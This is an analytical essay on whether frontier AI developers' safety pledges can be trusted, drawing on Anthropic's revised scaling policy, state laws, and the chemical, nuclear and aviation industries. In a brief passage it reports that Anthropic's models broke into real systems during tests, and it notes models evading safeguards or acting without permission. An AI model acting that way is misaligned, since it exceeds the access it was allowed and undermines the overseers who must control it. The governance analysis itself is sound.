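The newest pledge is also one of the vaguest. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. The meeting led to ten principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, published on 4 December. According to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), they call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans always to stay in control because the "stakes are ultimate". Others concern the environment, fulfilling work, education and sharing AI's benefits fairly.

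It isn't clear who has promised what under the Dumfries House Principles on AI. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon were among the contributors, but doesn't call the companies signatories. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse cites the BBC in calling several of them signatories, and adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

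The Ditchley Foundation says the principles aim to help people judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation. That is a reasonable aim, but a developer's endorsement of the principles should hardly change an outsider's view of that developer, because they include no test a company could fail or deadline it could miss. The White House accord of September 2026 does have deadlines, though LaCasse reports that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

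### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause was far more specific, and for more than two years many people treated it as the strongest in the industry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage from the 2023 policy in which the safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also described the policy as a public promise to train or release potentially catastrophic models only with measures to keep the risks acceptable.

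The promise always had an exception. In the first version, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding.

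Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards aren't ready for a more dangerous model | Pause, with an exception for careless rivals | No general promise to pause |
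| Current protections against help with biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by hostile states | A company commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the industry |
| Public assessment of overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

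If Anthropic has two close rivals, one careful and one careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from both promises, and Anthropic judges for itself whether the rival is careless.

### Were Anthropic's reasons good enough?

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished.

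Second, Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the American government had come to put competitiveness first. Third, one company might be unable to meet the stricter requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to reach, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

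The policy's own main argument is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old policy punished honesty, because a company that would have to pause after declaring that a threshold had been crossed has a reason not to declare it.

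These are serious arguments, but the one about competition is weaker than it looks. The old exception already allowed Anthropic to continue if a rival was careless, and it said that Anthropic would then make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act. So under the old policy Anthropic started from strict safeguards and had to justify lowering them. Now it starts from weaker ones and adds more if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed, make no exception for careless rivals. (Anthropic could reply that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable.)

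Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. An actual pause would also have been a believable warning to governments, because it would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic. Governments won't be as alarmed if Anthropic reports that the risk is too high but justifies releasing the model anyway. Williams and Freund also suggest promises that Anthropic could easily have kept on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

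Even so, they became more positive about the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Outsiders have already learned things from METR's reviews of those reports that they might never have learned under the old policy.

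Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless.

Anthropic activated its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, as its policy required, and version 3.0 of the policy keeps them. The record suggests that a developer's promise is decent evidence that it will take precautions it can take without much sacrifice, but poor evidence that it will stop while its competitors continue. Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means the promise to pause had not been tested when Anthropic dropped it.

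### The November statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public attack on Anthropic nine months later. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

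*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the announcement, the Center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They disagree about almost everything else in AI, so they are hard to dismiss as a single faction.

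The statement is unfair in saying that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, because the company announced the new policy in a long post that explained what had gone wrong with the old one. The complaint about branding is stronger, because a company that has hired people and won customers partly by promising to pause keeps some of that benefit after it withdraws the promise.

### Reputation, expulsion and lost business

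Anybody can damage a developer's reputation, and people have used this penalty most. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. Anthropic's share sale still raised a record sum of more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Nobody knows what investors would have paid without the statement, but Anthropic evidently withstood the criticism. Investors also care mainly about profit, and a company that won't pause may well earn more.

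Another weakness of reputational penalties is that they fall hardest on the companies that promise most. A developer that never promised to pause can't be accused of breaking that promise. If critics punish broken promises severely and ignore missing ones, a sensible company will promise less.

A consortium's members decide whether to expel a developer. The Frontier Model Forum, whose criteria set no penalties, has not announced any expulsions. Members have little reason to expel a rival for loosening its policies when they may want to loosen their own next year.

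Customers can leave, but a business that buys a coding assistant rarely suffers when the developer weakens a promise about biological weapons. Large buyers could do more by writing the promise into their contracts.

Insurers could make following the developer's own framework a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the developer ignored it. That might work for ordinary losses, such as a customer's stolen data. But Anthropic has warned in its share filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Like an auditor with few assets, an insurer that pays only up to a fixed limit has no financial reason to care about damage beyond it.

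### Contracts, investors and consumers

A published policy usually isn't a contract with the public, so most people can't sue when a company changes it. A customer, lender or evaluator with a written agreement can sue if the developer breaks a clause in that agreement, but has to prove a loss to win damages. There is no well-known case of anyone enforcing a frontier developer's safety policy this way.

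Securities law now matters more because Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The SEC can penalise a company that misleads investors about something important, and shareholders can sue for their losses. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. It could apply the same rules to a false claim about safety testing. But shareholders can only recover money they lost, so they have no claim if a developer breaks a promise and endangers the public but its share price rises.

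Consumer protection law covers deceptive statements more widely. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it in November 2024 against Evolv, whose AI scanners were supposed to detect weapons at the entrances to schools and other buildings. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated what the scanners could find. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but included no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule.

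Such laws work better against false statements of fact than against broken promises. If a developer says its biology filters run on every conversation and they don't, the statement is false when it is made. If it says it will pause and then changes its mind, a court would normally want evidence that it never meant to pause, or that it kept advertising the promise after dropping it.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets private groups sue too, if they have lost money or property. A court can order the defendant to stop a practice or return money, but it can't award damages under this law. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits want to block the companies' development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The court has not ruled yet.

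The complaint uses the companies' own warnings against them, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". It is fair to ask why somebody who believes this keeps building AI. But if companies lose lawsuits because of their candid warnings, their lawyers will tell them to stop giving any, and outsiders will know less.

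### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California and New York have passed laws that directly address broken safety commitments by AI developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million face the strictest duties and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

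Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small next to the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share sale. The EU's fines are a much bigger threat because they can grow with a company's turnover. A California investigation could still hurt a company by forcing it to hand over documents.

Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and is then bound by the new version. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. A developer can therefore put its ambitious promises in one document and the ones a state can enforce in another.

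An early dispute showed that even enforceable commitments are hard to apply. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI's framework seemed to require for any model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because SB 53 holds companies to their own wording, it gives them a reason to keep that wording vague.

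New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed limits of $10 million and $30 million before negotiations with the governor.

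Both states could strengthen these laws without writing any technical rules. They could require a developer to give 90 days' public notice before weakening its framework, and to follow the old version in the meantime. Customers, employees and legislators would then have time to object before the change took effect.

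## When industry self-regulation has worked

California and New York hold each developer to a framework it wrote itself. In some older industries, companies have written rules for one another and tried to enforce them. Jennifer Nash observes that US trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public or the government distrusts. The two best-known programmes of this kind followed disasters. Chemical companies set up one, which has had mixed results, and US nuclear plant operators set up the other, which many people consider a success.

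### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. In 1989 members of the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, ratified a programme named Responsible Care, which the association made a condition of membership.

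The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. One board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes told companies to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

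The first major test of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, was King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). It compared members with other chemical companies using the toxic emissions that US factories have to report, weighting each chemical by how poisonous it is. In 1990 the members were larger and better known than the rest (judged by which names business students recognised), and they were dirtier than other companies in the same line of business.

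In one analysis, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members over the next six years. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, membership had no significant effect. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that had nothing to do with Responsible Care. Members improved at about the same rate as before the programme, while non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted the attention of campaigners and others to companies outside it.

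Comparisons like this are difficult because companies choose whether to join. If those that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) partly addressed this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by looking at companies with several plants. If political pressure in New Jersey led Dow Chemical to join, for example, its Louisiana plant would become a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. A change in that plant's pollution would therefore be better evidence of what membership does.

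Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of progress. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reported increases of 7–9% in pollution per employee, and only in some of the analyses. Neither version found that members' plants polluted less on average.

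### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that Responsible Care reduced serious accidents, meaning those that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. Its main estimate is that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, estimated a fall of only 0.66 per 100.

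The smaller estimate, a fall of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, is easier to believe. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The main estimate assumes that the members' rate would have been 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. That estimate is also statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. The smaller fall would still be a reduction of roughly 30%, enough to prevent many deaths and injuries.

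Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do things that were already in their interest, which would explain why it reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion wrecks a company's plant, injures its staff and raises its insurance costs. Managers can often prevent one by being more attentive, and workers have every reason to cooperate. Reducing pollution usually means buying new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the study were unregulated, so a company gained little by emitting less.

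Frontier AI developers' problems divide in much the same way. A developer suffers directly if thieves steal its model weights or a rival copies its model, so companies have good reasons to cooperate on security. It gains much less from preventing someone from using its model to make a biological weapon, and stronger safeguards may annoy paying customers. The chemical industry's record suggests that a consortium's progress on security would be poor evidence of equal progress on preventing weapons misuse.

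### What outside certification added

For its first 15 years or so, Responsible Care had no compulsory outside checks. In 1992 a campaign group asked 192 members' plants nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to supply the information.

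From 2005 every member had to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. Critics had asked for this, but it seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. An early version of the study had reported an improvement, but the published version did not. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. A small effect could still exist, but a large one would probably have shown up.

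This may be partly because the auditors certified management systems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the new Responsible Care system followed a plan-do-check-act cycle, which a company can run well without choosing ambitious targets. The timing may also matter, since by 2002 the association itself recognised that government regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements. Li and colleagues found that, from 1995 to 2010, membership no longer significantly reduced accidents, perhaps because other companies had become safer too.

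The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is more favourable to certification. Potoski and Prakash's 2005 study linked certification to better compliance with government rules. Li and colleagues cite research that found improved environmental performance at certified facilities, particularly among early adopters, and a study that found less waste and lower use of resources. But companies usually choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care members had to get a certificate to stay in their trade association. A company that volunteers may already intend to improve, and researchers can only partly correct for that. So these results don't show that requiring every frontier developer to get certified would have the same effect.

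### Which companies keep their promise to police themselves

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the government that they would find and correct their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

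This complicates some common advice. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, argues that effective programmes use the threat of regulation or pressure from nongovernmental organisations to discipline members. Both findings can be right. A threat is a good way to get a company to make a promise, but the company may do so mainly to end the threat. Regular inspection gives it a reason to keep the promise.

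The finding about poor records is a problem for self-regulation in AI, because a voluntary scheme would probably work best for developers that are already careful, and outsiders most want the careless ones to change.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. By December the industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects US nuclear plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considers INPO a surprising success for self-regulation. The companies were hostages in the sense that an accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power for all of them.

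INPO's close ties to the companies it oversees make it look, at first, unlikely to work. The industry set it up and those companies pay for it, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. Its board consists mainly of their chief executives. The best short description of how INPO operates is by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered in 2011 whether the oil industry should copy it. INPO then covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 companies.

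An INPO team visited each site every two years. Of the team's 20 or so members, about a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were plant staff who joined for that inspection only and had to come from other companies. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. They watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and avoided checklists, because INPO didn't want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

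INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. About 40% of plants got a 1, slightly more got a 2, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO named only the plants with a 1, and one former executive compared the honour to winning an Academy Award.

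Besides avoiding embarrassment, the companies had a financial reason to earn good grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They insured their plants through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades and charged less for better ones. No company had tried to leave INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would probably have lost its cover.

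INPO was also well funded. It employed about 400 people, matched industry pay, and had a budget of $99 million in 2010. That is 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's most recent annual revenue, though the Forum's members are far richer than electricity companies.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

The case that made INPO's reputation also shows how much INPO depended on the government. In December 1984 its inspectors reported declining performance at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's nuclear plant. A year later they rated the plant 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described what happened next in a letter that the company's John Austin (1988) later forwarded to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator.

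INPO wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a team to check on progress. In late 1986 it raised the plant's grade to 4. Less than five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping at work. Interviewees also described video games, paper-ball fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO's inspectors had correctly identified a badly run plant, but they hadn't made the company fix it. The report that led to the shutdown came from General Electric engineers working there under contract, who went to the NRC after failing to get the company's managers to act. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), an NRC staff paper, confirms that the order followed information received that March. The National Commission instead writes that INPO's concerns prompted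 the shutdown, and says that a grade of 5 triggers one. The claim about grades may describe later practice, but the NRC didn't order Peach Bottom to close until 15 months after the plant first got a 5.

INPO had far more influence once the plant was closed. INPO's panel of industry experts objected that the company was blaming the operators for management's failures. The company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, but Pate insisted until it gave way. In January 1988, Pate wrote to the company's directors and asked the company to share the letter with the insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs.

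The NRC let the plant restart in 1989. The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest the NRC had ever imposed. The fine was therefore a small part of the cost, almost all of which came from being unable to run the plant. California's maximum penalty for a frontier developer that breaks its own framework is $1 million per violation, which is close to the size of that fine.

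### How much of the credit belongs to INPO

US nuclear plants became much safer by several measures after 1979. They had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, for example, and none has had a meltdown since. But every company joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Over the same period the NRC tightened its rules, plants gained experience, and companies learned that they sell more electricity when their reactors rarely shut down.

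The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of improved safety than it sounds. A hundred reactors running for 30 years add up to 3,000 reactor-years. Even at an alarming rate of one meltdown per 2,000 reactor-years, there would be a 22% chance of seeing none in that time. Smaller problems were much more frequent, so their decline is better evidence of improvement, though it doesn't show who caused the improvement.

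Some critics doubt both the industry's checks and the government's. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too gently, and has asked whether an organisation paid by the industry can be impartial. The group's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* reported that NRC inspectors found about as many problems as the plants' own testing did, although in theory the owners should have found them all first. POGO, a watchdog group, complained that the NRC had not yet verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made.

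INPO's secrecy makes these disputes hard to settle. INPO shows a plant's results only to the plant's managers, the industry's chief executives, the insurer and, if the problems are serious, the NRC. Managers may be franker with inspectors who won't publish what they say. But people living near Peach Bottom in 1986 had no way to learn that the plant had INPO's worst grade. INPO may well have made nuclear companies more trustworthy while giving the public little help in deciding which plants to trust.

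For frontier AI, it would be better to publish the grades and keep the detailed findings private. As INPO's defenders could object, executives would probably spend some of their energy arguing for better grades. But there are only a few developers, and keeping the grades private would leave the public knowing nothing about differences between them that could matter a great deal.

### Conditions for trusting self-regulation

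These cases suggest six conditions. The table compares the nuclear programme with Responsible Care before 2005 and with frontier AI today.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared fate | Strong | Moderate | Uncertain, and weakened by competition |
| Few members | 26 companies, all in INPO | About 180, with many companies outside | Few, but several outside the main consortium |
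| Measurable outcomes | Emergency shutdowns, radiation doses | Emissions and accidents | No agreed measures |
| Inspection | Every site, every two years | Self-assessment, then weak peer review | Mostly by invitation |
| Real sanctions | Peer pressure, insurance, lost jobs | Mostly peer pressure | Mostly bad publicity |
| Public backstop | A regulator that can close plants | Safety and pollution regulators, with gaps | Mainly fines |

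No study has tested the whole list, and two industries are too few to show which conditions are essential. King and Lenox put most weight on sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. The Peach Bottom case supports their view, since INPO's inspectors were informed but could not impose the sanctions that the NRC and the insurer could.

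### Shared fate when companies compete

Nuclear companies had unusually little reason to seek an advantage over one another by doing less on safety, because government regulation limited competition between them. A company that closed a reactor for an extra month of repairs didn't lose its customers to a rival. A frontier AI developer might lose customers if it delayed a model for a month.

Competition can also reduce a developer's incentive to help prevent accidents at rival companies. In the earlier example of shared blame, a serious incident at one of five developers cost each of them $2 billion. Suppose customers then leave the developer that had the incident and bring each of the other four $1.5 billion in new business. Each of the four would lose a net $500 million, so it would have much less reason to spend money on preventing accidents elsewhere. If the new business were worth $3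 billion, each would gain a net $1 billion from the incident.

This argument is strong for incidents that people blame on one company, such as a leak of customers' data, but weaker for a catastrophe. If a model helped somebody start an epidemic, governments might restrict every developer, and the customers that rivals gained would do little to offset their losses. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry stopped expanding for more than three decades. AI developers would share a fate if a catastrophe caused a similar reaction, but this gives them a reason to self-regulate only if they expect it beforehand.

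AI developers have so far had little reason to believe that one company's mistake can stop the whole industry. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. This was far less serious than a nuclear meltdown, but it did not keep Anthropic from holding a record share sale that November.

Companies can also share a reputation without sharing a danger. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish lose their own fish, whereas a chemical trade association can protect its members by changing what people think about pollution. For this reason, the National Commission said that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group, should not run a safety body for offshore drilling. The Frontier Model Forum at least has a policy against lobbying.

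### Members, measurement and inspection

Frontier AI has fewer leading companies than nuclear power had, which should make it easier to notice when one of them isn't doing its share. But SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and someone refused help by a member's model can try one of theirs. INPO had less trouble with outsiders because reactors can't move abroad and it could rely on the insurer to keep every operator as a member.

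AI does worst on measurement. US law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner belonged to Responsible Care. Without those reports, economists could not have discovered that the programme wasn't reducing pollution. No AI developer has to publish figures that outsiders can compare on how often its models evade their safeguards or act without permission, and a developer that chose to publish a figure could make it look good by monitoring less. In ten years' time, researchers might be unable to tell whether a consortium had improved AI safety considerably or not at all.

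Without figures from before a new self-regulatory scheme begins and from companies outside it, even its supporters won't be able to show that it works. A government could fix part of this problem fairly cheaply by requiring all large developers to report the same incidents in the same way, starting before the scheme does.

Inspection has improved quickly at one company. METR's team of six at Anthropic is smaller than an INPO team, but it stays longer and has some freedom to publish. Other developers have allowed less, and none is required to admit inspectors. INPO's use of staff from other plants would also be hard to copy. A visiting engineer from OpenAI could learn things at Google that are worth billions of dollars, and discussions between the two companies could raise antitrust concerns. The National Commission warned of both problems when it considered an INPO for the oil industry. Permanent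 inspectors who don't work for any developer could avoid most of these problems if they were paid well enough to stay.

### Sanctions and the public backstop

INPO could threaten a company's insurance because every nuclear plant needed cover and bought it from the same mutual insurer. Frontier developers can operate without insurance against a catastrophe, so losing cover would be a much weaker threat. Peer pressure among chief executives might work better, but only if they saw one another's results and cared more about a bad grade than about falling behind competitors.

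Part of the case for a public backstop is that self-regulation has failed without one. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission set up a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The commission's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008, after banks including Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market.

Frontier AI has no regulator that inspects every developer as the NRC inspects every nuclear plant. The European Commission's power to fine developers comes closest to a serious penalty, and one large fine would probably strengthen the Code of Practice more than another dozen signatories would. But a fine comes after the violation, and an order to stop using a model, like the order to close Peach Bottom, would give managers a much stronger reason to listen to an inspector's warnings.

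A successful scheme can reduce the government oversight that backs it up. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members got fewer planned government inspections than other chemical companies, and possibly more lenient ones. Inspectors with too little time go where they expect trouble, and membership looked like a sign of good behaviour, though the research on pollution suggests that it wasn't. Regulators who offer AI developers lighter treatment for joining a scheme should keep inspecting some members at random, at least until they have evidence that members are safer.

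## Certification of aircraft, medical devices, electrical goods and cars

Regulators can also be too lax when they check products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, let Boeing's staff do most of the checking on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months. Private certifiers check medical devices in Europe and electrical goods in the United States. American car makers certify their own cars, and crash test results are published afterwards.

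| | Aircraft (US) | Medical devices (EU) | Electrical goods (US) | Cars (US) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the requirements | The FAA | EU lawmakers, with detail in European standards | Mostly private standards bodies | A federal agency, with harder tests from rating groups |
| Who checks | The FAA and staff it authorises at the manufacturer | Private certifiers, for riskier devices | Private laboratories | The manufacturer, then outside crash testers |
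| Who pays the checker | The public pays the FAA, and the manufacturer pays its own staff | The manufacturer | Insurers at first, now the manufacturer | Taxpayers and insurers pay for the ratings |
| Main evidence | Safety analysis, flight and ground tests | Design files, clinical data, factory audits | Tests on samples, factory visits | Crash tests |
| After an accident | A separate agency investigates, and the FAA can ground planes | National authorities can order a recall | A federal agency can seek a recall | A federal agency can order a recall |

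### How an aircraft gets its certificate

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, before it can sell a new model. Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA decides whether it does. For the 737-7, the smallest version of the 737 MAX, Boeing's *FAA certifies 737-7* (2026) lists nearly 700 hours of flight tests, about 350 hours of ground tests and tens of thousands of pages of documents.

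Aircraft certification requires more severe failures to be rarer. Under the guidance in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that significantly reduces safety margins should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a failure that could kill a few people, and once in a billion hours for a catastrophic failure, which usually means losing the plane.

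A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate that last figure by flying. Testing a system for 700 hours without a failure would rule out only failure rates above roughly one in 230 hours (at the usual 95% confidence level). Engineers have to calculate lower rates than that. If two computers each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion. The engineers then look for anything that could disable both at once, such as a fire or a shared design error.

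The FAA doesn't accept the arithmetic alone if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part is. When software is too complicated to test in every possible state, the FAA accepts evidence about how carefully the manufacturer developed it. That evidence resembles what a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but the FAA requires more of it when a malfunction could do more harm.

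### How the 737 MAX passed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in certain conditions, using a reading from one of two sensors on the fuselage. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight set off MCAS more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and its pilots also lost control. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

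The rule against single failures should have prevented this design, but it applies only to failures that somebody has recognised as catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical. Boeing expected pilots to correct any malfunction, although most of them didn't know that MCAS existed. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic".

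Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA knew about that test. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer still pays them. The FAA was supposed to keep the novel and safety-critical work for itself. It delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

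At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives agreed. Four representatives knew about the ten-second result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS activate wrongly, as later happened.

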